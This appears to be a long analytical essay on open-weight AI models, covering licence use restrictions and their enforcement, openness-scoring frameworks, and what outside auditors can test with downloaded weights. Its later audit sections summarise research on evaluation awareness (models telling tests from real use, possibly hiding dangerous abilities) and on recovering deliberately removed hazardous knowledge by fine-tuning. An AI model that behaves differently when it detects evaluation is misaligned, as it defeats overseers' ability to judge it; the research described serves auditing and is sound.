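Open-source developers have a practical reason to reject use restrictions. A program may contain hundreds of components by different people, and if each came with its own list of forbidden purposes, nobody could safely combine them. It also matters who writes the list. Henderson and Lemley favour enforcing some narrow bans but suggest that a blanket ban on medical diagnosis may do more harm than good.

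Chae and colleagues argue that developers should replace general software licences with model-specific licences that forbid a standard list of uses. They reason that documentation can inform people about risks but can't set limits or make anyone responsible for breaking them. Developers have made the same argument to governments. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to Llama 2's acceptable-use policy, which prohibits specific high-risk uses.

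A developer can't easily combine a permissive licence with a list of banned uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the Qwen model cards don't mention it, and Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights with no such limits. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence would often override such a policy. Kluwer Copyright Blog describes the reverse problem in RAIL, whose terms are arguably incompatible with accepted definitions of open source, whatever their aims. I think "arguably" is too cautious, because a licence that forbids medical advice discriminates against a field of endeavour, even if the ban is wise.

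### Whether a ban stops anyone

The best-documented test of a use restriction involves Llama 2. Meta's terms prohibited using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, described a military tool called ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that the researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer military questions and help with intelligence work. In another paper, researchers at a Chinese state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies.

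Meta told the reporters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. In a further statement, it called the alleged role of one outdated model "irrelevant" given China's own spending on AI (Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). On 4 November, three days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors, which Deccan Herald described as an exception to the company's military ban. The announcement, Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), named 14 partner companies and did not mention ChatBIT. Meta had probably planned the change before the report appeared, since so many partners were involved. It later extended access to allied governments (Meta, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025).

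The ban did not stop a determined user, but the case doesn't show that much harm followed. The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records, and Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do. The case also supports the open-source objection about who writes the list, because Meta could change which armies were allowed to use Llama without anyone else's agreement.

Stable Diffusion is a more worrying example because identifiable people were harmed. Its terms prohibit harassment and similar abuse, yet people regularly modified it to make sexual images of others without their consent. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce any responsible-use term, even where the misuse was obvious.

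Bans on certain uses probably restrain companies with something to lose more than they restrain criminals. Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that the coding company Cursor launched a model in 2026 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Within a day a developer found Kimi's name in a technical response, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, raised concerns about a licence violation. The dispute was over the licence's credit clause, not a dangerous use, but it suggests that a licence can cause trouble for a well-known business. A criminal running Kimi on a private machine would not expose the model's name to outsiders in this way.

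### Whether bans deter legitimate research

Researchers who test a model's safety often try to make it misbehave. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and Henderson and Lemley point out that the terms contain no exception for good-faith research. A university whose lawyers read the ban literally might refuse to approve a study of how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, while people planning to misuse the model would probably ignore the ban.

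Other clauses cause problems that Meta may not have intended. The Llama 4 policy forbids "representing that the use of Llama 4 or outputs are human-generated", presumably to prevent fraud. Psychologists who study whether people trust machine-written advice sometimes need to tell participants that a person wrote it. If Llama 4 wrote the advice, they would break the policy, even if an ethics board approved the experiment and they explained the deception afterwards.

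Henderson and Lemley rely on researchers' complaints as evidence that restrictive terms discourage safety work, so the size of the effect is unclear. A developer could easily reduce the effect by adding an exception for good-faith testing, but the licence would still not be open source.

### Whether bans provide a remedy after harm

If copyright fails, a developer can sue for breach of contract. People who download Llama from Meta's official page click to accept the terms, which helps show that they agreed. But others re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who gets a copy that way may never have agreed to anything. US courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law permits. The federal appeals court in Chicago has generally enforced such contracts, while courts in some other regions have become more sceptical. Disputes under Llama's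 licence go to courts in California, where the law is unsettled, and a judgment there would have little effect on a military institute in Beijing.

Computer-crime law is unlikely to fill the gap. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that people with lawful access to a system don't commit a hacking offence merely by misusing it, and someone who downloads weights has access to the entire model. The US Copyright Office has also said that bypassing a model's safeguards, or removing them by fine-tuning, doesn't count as breaking a digital lock.

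Even a fully enforceable ban would mainly give rights to the developer. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image has no agreement with the company that released the image generator, so she would have to rely on the company to sue. It may not want to, because many developers trained their models on text from websites whose terms forbade it, and a court victory for restrictive terms could be used against them. Llama 4's licence does require users to cover Meta's costs if their use of the model leads someone else to sue Meta, but this does not protect the victim.

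Public authorities can act against harmful uses of a model without relying on its licence. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images without consent, under California's unfair-competition law. Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislators ban harmful uses directly, because laws go through a political process and apply to everyone, including people who never saw the licence terms. They accept that private terms have one advantage in the United States, where the constitution prevents the government from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a company could prohibit by contract.

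California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content and to require by contract that licensees keep the labelling working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the licence terms will have much force, but the Act also orders the licensee to stop using the system, and that duty applies whether or not copyright protects the weights. Someone still has to find the licensee, and the developer of a downloadable model usually has no list of who has a copy.

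## Openness measured in degrees

The OSAID and the licence rules are both pass-or-fail tests. Some researchers would rather measure openness by degree, because two models that fail the same definition can differ greatly in what their developers released. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who study language at Radboud University in the Netherlands, describe openness as composite and gradient, meaning that it has several parts and each can be more or less open. They compare it to press freedom and contrast it with temperature, which is a single quantity. The World Press Freedom Index combines political, legal and sociocultural conditions, so readers need to know what went into a country's rank to understand it.

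### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts model releases into three classes. It separates two things people often mean by "open". Completeness is how many of the model's components the developer has released. Openness is whether each component has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. In the presentation *MOT*, Le Hors (2026), a co-chair of the Linux Foundation group behind the Framework, treats openness in this sense as strictly binary. Only completeness comes in degrees, and White and colleagues warn readers not to mistake their classes for a gradient of openness.

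The Framework has 17 components, two or three of them optional. The components include a model card, which describes a model's uses, performance and risks, and a data card, which summarises what a dataset contains and how the developer collected it.

| Class | What the developer must release | What this allows, according to Le Hors |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Using and fine-tuning the model, building products |
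| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus training code, inference code, and evaluation code and data | Understanding the training process, checking benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the datasets, the data-preparation code and intermediate checkpoints | Studying the data, reproducing a similar model |

A developer lists what it has released, checks each licence, and takes the highest class for which it has every required component. If a Class III item is missing or its licence restricts use, the release gets no class. White and colleagues therefore count EleutherAI's GPT-J, released under Apache 2.0, as open. Although BigScience published far more about BLOOM than most developers do about their models, they call BLOOM "source-available" because of its Responsible AI Licence. A release with no licence also gets no class, and White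 and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of models on Hugging Face had none.

White and colleagues match the licence to the component. They ask for an OSI-approved licence for code and prefer an open-data licence for weights, which they regard as data. Datasets in Class I are an exception and may have any licence or none. But White and colleagues also write, in the paper's list of limitations, that the data needs an open licence, and Le Hors's slides require one for every component. Under that stricter reading, it would be hard for a model trained on ordinary web pages to reach Class I.

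Developers classify their own models with an online tool that issues a badge, and anyone who thinks a badge is wrong can file a dispute. The Framework therefore depends on developers being honest, as White and colleagues acknowledge.

The Open Source Initiative based the checklist for its definition, the OSAID, on the Framework. It suggests picturing the OSAID's requirements as a bar laid over the Framework's three classes, though they don't match any one class. The OSAID requires the code that processed and filtered the data, which the Framework requires only in Class I, so a Class II model can fail the OSAID. A hospital's model can meet the OSAID without releasing the patient records it was trained on, but it can't reach Class I without them.

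### Fourteen dimensions and a public ranking

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) judges a model on 14 dimensions in three groups. Five concern the availability of the training code, the base model's data and weights, and the data and weights from post-training. Six concern documentation: how well the developer has documented the code and the architecture, and whether there is a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet, which describes the training data in a standard way. The last three concern access: a software package, an API and the licence.

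Each dimension gets one of three marks. For the base model's data, "open" means that outsiders can inspect all the training datasets, "partial" means some of them, and "closed" means none. Anyone can propose a mark but must link it to evidence from the developer, such as official documentation, a preprint or source code. An expert reviews the proposal before it appears. To rank the models, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse give 1 point for open, 0.5 for partial and 0 for closed, and add up the points, weighting every dimension equally. A model with a missing dataset therefore loses one or two points, whereas the Framework excludes it from Class I.

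The two schemes also disagreed about licences. In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave full marks for either a Responsible AI Licence or an OSI-approved one, and considered Responsible AI Licences more suitable for all but minimal-risk systems. The later version of their questions, on the European Open Source AI Index, mentions only OSI-approved licences.

Their survey covered 40 text generators and 6 image generators, all marketed as open. Ai2's OLMo Instruct, BigScience's BloomZ and LLM360's AmberChat ranked highest. Models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low, and roughly the bottom third of the text generators released little beyond their weights. Almost half of the text generators would have counted as open if judged on weights alone, but only a handful if judged on post-training. Peer-reviewed papers had nearly disappeared, and companies announced models in blog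 posts with tables of selected benchmark results.

Most of the image generators were closed, with Stable Diffusion the clear exception. Because image models usually have no instruction-tuning stage, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced the two instruction-tuning dimensions with watermarking and the filtering of users' requests. A developer earned marks for documenting its filter, even if it was strict. They concede that they examined training data only superficially. Developers combine and edit huge datasets in ways that are hard to retrace, so a good mark for data means that material is available, not necessarily that it is complete.

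That was the position in early 2024. The survey's successor, the European Open Source AI Index, listed 123 systems on 27 August 2026, apparently in order of openness. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, was first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. Among better-known models, Kimi K2.5 was 82nd, Mistral Large 3 96th and Alibaba's Qwen 118th. When Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025, the index commented that "Europe needs AI-ready data, not more weights".

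The ranking also shows how much openness varies within a company. Meta's speech-recognition system Omnilingual ASR and its small language model MobileLLM were 16th and 17th, while Llama 4 was 86th. OpenAI's speech model Whisper was 20th and its language model gpt-oss was 61st. So it makes little sense to call either company open or closed.

Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, came last. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Proton objected that Lumo "isn't a model" but a product that uses open models. If so, Lumo's rank compares an application with models. The reviewers had included it partly because Proton advertised it as open. They also had a fair complaint, because they could not work out at the time which models it used.

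### Release and disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on what they disclose. Two company reports from its latest edition, published in December 2025, show that how much a company discloses can differ from how openly it releases its models.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta the point on the question of which of a company's own products supplied the most training data. Meta had answered that it trained Llama 4 on public data, licensed data and information from its own services, including publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts. A company that had never released any weights could have earned the same point. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry quotes the same statement as evidence on the base model's data, but its criterion is whether Meta has documented its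 sources comprehensively and made them available. A list of broad categories does neither. Meta's statement discloses something Instagram users might well want to know, but it gives researchers nothing to inspect.

DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds gaps in the company's account of the training data. DeepSeek had explained how it acquired data for V3, the model it built R1 on, but not whether some of it, such as e-books, came from its own web crawling or from existing datasets. It had acknowledged using synthetic data to turn V3 into R1, but had not fully explained how it acquired the data for that step.

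In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised an earlier edition of the Stanford index for not opening its individual data points to scrutiny. The 2025 reports print companies' answers and reviewers' comments next to the scores, so the criticism applies less to them.

Other evaluators have also found that a single model can rate high on permission and low on disclosure. In the draft specification in its *Openness Index V1.0*, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the top mark of 3 for its licence and 0 for disclosure of its pretraining data.

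### Three models compared

In 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick under its own restrictive licence, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, and Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 32B Think with its data and code. The European Open Source AI Index publishes its evidence for each model in its Llama 4, GPT OSS and OLMo entries. The marks below come from applying the index's published questions to that evidence, with 0 where an entry is blank. They are not the index's own marks, and its reviewers may have decided some cases differently.

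| Dimension | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model data | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Post-training data | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base-model weights | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Final weights | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Training code | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code documentation | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Architecture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Preprint | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model card | 1 | 1 | 1 |
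| Datasheet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Licence | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | 3 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Package | 1 | 0 | Not listed |
| API | 0.5 | 1 | Not listed |

The total excludes the last two rows because the European index stopped listing packages and APIs sometime between December 2025 and April 2026, and its Olmo entry is the newest of the three.

Llama's weights get half a point because people have to accept Meta's licence and provide personal information to download them. For gpt-oss-120b, the index links both kinds of weights to the same download and names no separate base model, so one set of files earns two points. Its licence gets half a point because Apache 2.0 covers only the weights. The entries for its data and training code are blank, perhaps because reviewers found nothing or because nobody filled them in, though Artificial Analysis also gave it 0 for pretraining data. Olmo loses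 half a point because its peer-reviewed paper seems to cover only part of the work.

Llama 4 fails the OSAID because of its licence, its missing training code and its limited description of its training data. On this evidence, gpt-oss-120b also fails, but only on code and data. Olmo appears to pass, as an earlier OLMo did in the OSI's tests.

The Framework is harder to apply. Llama 4 gets no class because of its licence. Olmo probably reaches Class I, but this can't be confirmed from the European index, which has no dimension for checkpoints or evaluation code. A strict assessor would give gpt-oss-120b no class, because OpenAI seems to have published no data card and the open licence doesn't cover the documentation. Assessors may be more lenient in practice. Smith and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1, a similar release without its training data, was in Class III in January 2025. If a few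 paragraphs about data in a technical report can serve as a data card, gpt-oss-120b might qualify as well.

| Scheme | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID | Fails on licence, code and data information | Fails on code and data information | Appears to pass |
| Model Openness Framework | No class | No class, or Class III on a lenient reading | Probably Class I |
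| Dimensions, out of 12 | 3 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

All three schemes rank Olmo as the most open, and they differ mainly over the middle model, gpt-oss-120b. The OSAID puts it in the same category as Llama 4. The Framework, read leniently, separates the two and classifies gpt-oss-120b as an "Open Model". The dimensions place them close together, far behind Olmo.

DeepSeek R1 has had a similar reception. A participant in the OSI forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* states that it is not open source AI, and Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European index, call it "at best" open weights. Both judgments are consistent with its place in Class III. The permissions that Class III guarantees are most of what a start-up needs to build a product on R1, but they don't help a historian who wants to know which newspapers R1 was trained on.

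The schemes' ratings differ most for BLOOMZ. It ranks third out of 123 in the European index, but its licence restricts use, so it would get no class under the Framework and would not meet the OSAID.

### Totals, weightings and legal thresholds

A total score can hide the gap that matters most. Suppose a developer releases a model that gets full marks for everything except its post-training data, which is withheld. It scores 11 out of 12, half a point less than Olmo, which lost half a point for lacking a peer-reviewed paper. A researcher studying why the first model refuses certain medical questions may need the post-training data, but a missing paper would matter little to that work.

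Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that information is lost at each step from separate marks to a total, from a total to a grade like those on EU energy labels, and from a grade to a simple "open" or "closed". Their remedy is to publish every mark with its evidence, so that people can look past the total. This helps a researcher choosing a model, but not someone who only sees a model's rank in a news story.

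The Framework prevents a missing component from being averaged away, but it gives a developer that publishes all its data and code with one use restriction the same result as a developer that publishes nothing. Neither system accounts for why a developer withholds something. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that assessors should examine some data privately, such as a dataset that may contain images of child abuse, but a developer that withholds such data gets the same mark as one protecting a trade secret.

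The weighting is also open to dispute. gpt-oss-120b scores 2.5 out of 3 on weights and licence but nothing on the two kinds of data and the datasheet. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because it counts a model card as much as the entire pretraining dataset. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* instead gives marks from 0 to 3 and averages those for pretraining and post-training data. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the launch that OLMo scored 89 on this index and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67.

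A model's openness ranking can change a lot even if the model doesn't. In December 2025, when the European Open Source AI Index listed 14 dimensions, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked 28th out of 120. By August 2026, the index had 12 dimensions and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked 74th out of 123. Mistral Large 3 fell from 57th to 96th over the same period. Both companies sell access through an API, so the removal of the API dimension may account for part of the fall, although reviewers may also have revised other scores.

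Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply that people can set weights to suit their purpose, and that someone who cares about training data should give it more weight. They expect companies to lobby for heavy weights on whatever is easiest to release, but publishing the separate marks limits what lobbying can achieve. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In the table above, Olmo equals or beats both other models on all 12 dimensions, so no weighting could put it behind them. But gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 could change places, because Llama scores higher on code documentation. The dispute over weights therefore matters much more for models in the middle of a ranking than for those at the top.

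Lawmakers, however, need a cutoff, because a developer either has a legal duty or doesn't. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest that regulators could choose one for openness, as countries do for alcohol in a driver's blood. But blood alcohol is a single quantity, while an openness score adds up points for different things, so a developer could choose which points to collect. If the cutoff were 6 out of 12, gpt-oss-120b could reach it without OpenAI releasing any training data or training code. More documentation would be enough, with half a point each for a full account of its architecture, a complete preprint and a peer-reviewed paper on part of the work.

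A better rule would name the dimensions on which a developer must do well, whatever its total score. This rule would again be a definition, much like the OSAID, and people would argue about the minimum instead of the weights. The separate marks would still be useful, because lawmakers could check which existing models would meet a proposed minimum before adopting it. Lawmakers would also have to decide who settles disputed marks. Half a point for a datasheet matters little in a public table, but a developer that lost an exemption over it would expect to be able to appeal.

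## What outsiders can audit with the weights alone

Most open releases consist of weights, inference code and some documentation, so outside auditors usually have little else to work with. An audit is an examination of a model by someone other than its developer, to test claims about its behaviour, contents or origin. Weights help a great deal in testing claims about behaviour, but much less in testing claims about what went into the training or why a model behaves as it does.

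### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. It takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software and security testing and adds two new ones.

| Level of access | What the auditor has | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Running test questions, searching for prompts that cause failures |
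| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Searches guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the developer's servers, without copying the weights | Reading activations, using gradients, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Full access to the weights | The same analyses, on a copy the auditor can keep |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results, details of deployment | Tracing a problem to the data or to a design decision |

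Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network calculates as it processes text. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output, and using them makes it much quicker to find inputs that cause failures.

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four levels, because an auditor can have either a model or its training data without the other. An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access, plus whatever information the developer chooses to publish.

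Researchers use the term "white-box" differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data and checkpoints in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box auditors typically don't get the training data. A company that advertises a "white-box audit" could therefore mean one with or without access to the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit unless the auditors disclose what access they had.

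### A copy that stays the same

Someone who downloads a model can test the same files months apart. They can also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the files, so that others can confirm they have the same version. An API customer can identify the model only by its name. The provider may update the model, compress it to save money, or send some requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that an undisclosed substitution could invalidate a researcher's findings, and that a dishonest provider could detect benchmark questions and treat them differently.

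If the model is open-weight, auditors can use a downloaded copy to check what an API really serves. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one way to do this. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the API and runs each response through a local copy of the advertised model. At every token, the local copy gives a probability for the token that the API returned, and a less probable token counts as more surprising. The auditor then calculates a score for the whole response:

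z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the advertised model wrote the response, its score, z, should usually be near zero. But honest providers choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and these settings shift the scores of the whole batch. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that best centres the batch on zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a limit on these outliers, the auditor runs the same procedure on the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. A provider that uses another model for one request in ten will tend to exceed that limit.

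TokenRhythm tried this on 26 API services that appeared honest based on their documentation and a short check, and on simulated mixtures of responses from the right and wrong models. The main collection contained 143,955 responses. No honest service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of the requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. Two earlier methods, including the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught nothing when TokenRhythm adapted them to the same conditions.

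In one setting, the new test never detected a 10% mixture of the previous Qwen release served from the developer's own platform, even with 400 ordinary user requests. A provider that passes may therefore still be substituting a closely related model for the advertised one.

Outsiders can't run such a test on a closed model because they have no reference copy. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that researchers who use an API often can't confirm which version they are testing or whether customers get the same one.

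### Testing without the developer

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests to rule out errors in its own set-up, then gave the model tests that Z.ai had not reported.

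PortBench is a private test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI (2026) found a similar discrepancy in April with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. CAISI had committed to its set in advance, so it could not choose tests for their results. Readers may still want an independent check, since CAISI is an American agency judging a foreign competitor. Open weights let others run one, although nobody else can rerun PortBench while it stays private.

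Running the model locally also helps keep an auditor's test secret. Questions sent to an API pass through someone else's servers, which gradually exposes the test. One of the tests in the DeepSeek evaluation is officially "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen its tasks. Auditors also can't lose access to a model they have downloaded. Tan and colleagues point out that API users can be monitored and can lose their access.

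Auditors who have the weights can run further tests without permission, but they need hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and CAISI ran it on the kind of specialised chips that large data centres use. Many university groups could not afford that hardware.

A downloaded model is also not the product most people use. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own API and warns that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system itself, because this gives direct evidence about it. But a provider might serve auditors a different model, and a model might behave differently when tested, so the paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice.

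### Reading the activations

Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. An auditor who sees only outputs will notice evaluation awareness if the model writes something like "this looks like a test", but could easily miss it otherwise.

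In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this awareness inside six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the resulting activations to get a direction, and could then measure how far any new prompt's activations lay along it.

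They tried this measure on 100 real conversations and 100 questions from a test of honesty, and repeated the trial with ten different samples. Its score was the chance that it would put a random conversation and a random test question in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The measure scored above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. Yet when another AI model judged 3,000 outputs from each model, at least 93.9% contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The internal measure was also almost useless for predicting which outputs would mention a test.

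The separation is real but modest, and at some layers the measure did worse than guessing. Test questions also differ from casual conversations in topic and style, so the direction may partly track style. Heidari and colleagues found that a random direction separated the prompts less well, but this doesn't rule out that possibility. A second experiment makes their interpretation more plausible. When they pushed activations towards the test-like side while a model was writing, its outputs mentioned being tested more often.

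A model that internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use may still behave the same way in both. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on this. In some experiments, altering a model's evaluation awareness changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open-weight reasoning models. An auditor who finds evaluation awareness therefore has reason to trust good test results less, but not to dismiss them.

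### Abilities that prompts miss

If a model fails every question on a subject, it may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it not to show what it has learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) observes that the two cases can look identical from behaviour alone. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which can help distinguish them.

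In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues used eight methods meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge from an open-weight Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five techniques that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or activations.

The original model had scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge. After removal, the eight versions scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The best prompts raised these scores only to between 27% and 39%. The best changes to the weights or activations raised them to at least 57% in seven of the eight versions, and the removal had damaged the eighth so badly that it had difficulty writing fluently. An auditor with only query access could have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

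Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, so a better score afterward doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. If a little training greatly improves the score, the model probably had most of the ability already, whereas an ability that appears only after long training on relevant material may be new. *Excess Description Length* proposes measuring this difference by estimating how much information a model absorbs from the fine-tuning data.

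These experiments are also relevant to closed models. Che and colleagues found that model versions that were easy to break with fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to prompts, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more than prompting did. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might achieve. Auditors of a closed model can run this test only if the developer lets them fine-tune it.

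### Replication by other groups

Research on evaluation awareness also shows how public weights let researchers check each other's work without asking a developer for access. In 2025, one group used the activations of Llama 3.3 to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Later that year, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applied the method to several families of models and reported that evaluation awareness grew steadily with size. In June 2026, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* re-examined the subject by comparing models of different sizes within the same family. Heidari and colleagues then reused another group's 16 pairs of prompts on six models.

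The security company Irregular also ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so readers can compare its results with CAISI's findings on the model's hacking abilities.

With the weights alone, outsiders can replicate tests of a model's behaviour but not its training. Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges this limit, although it lists independent scrutiny and replication among the benefits of open weights. The acknowledgement is somewhat more credible because Z.ai develops the GLM models and has an interest in presenting open weights favourably.

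### A score of 90% and a score of 70%

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model can then score above its real ability by recalling answers. An auditor with the training data could search it for the questions, but an auditor with only the weights has to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

Suppose a developer reports that its model scores 90% on a public test with 200 questions. An auditor downloads the model and gets the same result. The auditor then writes 200 new questions that seem about equally difficult, and the model scores 70% on them.

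Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. With 200 questions in each test, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28 points. With only 30 questions in each, as in some well-known mathematics tests, the interval would run from about 0 to 40 points, and the auditor could conclude very little.

The auditor can reasonably infer that the 90% score overstates how well the model will do on new questions like these. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the model, but the auditor can't yet infer that the model was trained on the test.

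The auditor can calculate how much memorisation it would take to explain the whole gap. If the model always gets memorised questions right and gets 70% of the others right, as it did with the fresh ones, then *m* + 0.7(1 − *m*) = 0.9, where *m* is the share of the public questions it has memorised. This makes *m* two-thirds, or about 133 of the 200 questions. The auditor can look for signs of memorisation, for example by giving the model the first half of each question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word.

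The weights allow a finer version of this check. The auditor can measure the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of each public question and compare it with the probability of a careful rewording. If the original wording is consistently much more probable, the training data probably included it. Finding no such difference is weaker evidence that the questions were absent, because the training data might have contained them only in translated or reworded form. The GPQA questions that got into Soofi S's training data, for instance, had been reworded.

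The fresh questions may also be harder. To test this, the auditor can run both sets on an older open-weight model whose files were published before the public test existed, and which therefore can't have been trained on its questions. If the older model scores 60% on the public test and 59% on the fresh one, the two are probably similar in difficulty. If it scores 60% and 42%, difficulty could account for nearly all of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because a question can be hard for one model and easy for another, but it is much more reliable than the auditor's impression.

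Another possible explanation is that the developer trained the model on thousands of problems in the same style as the public test, without including any of the actual questions. This is legitimate and can produce real skill, but the skill may not extend to questions with a slightly different format.

The auditor's settings can also affect the scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. If the auditor used the recommended prompt for the public test but not for the fresh questions, part of the gap in scores would come from the prompt.

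CAISI's results show how difficult this is in practice. They include a public test of software engineering, SWE-Bench Verified, and the private PortBench:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
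| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |

The last column isn't a reliable ranking of contamination, because the two tests require different work. In SWE-Bench, a model has to fix reported problems in well-known software projects, while in PortBench it has to rewrite whole tools. A model that is good at small repairs and bad at long tasks would have a large gap between its scores even without contamination. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro may well have been trained on some SWE-Bench material, but neither these scores nor access to their weights is enough to establish that.

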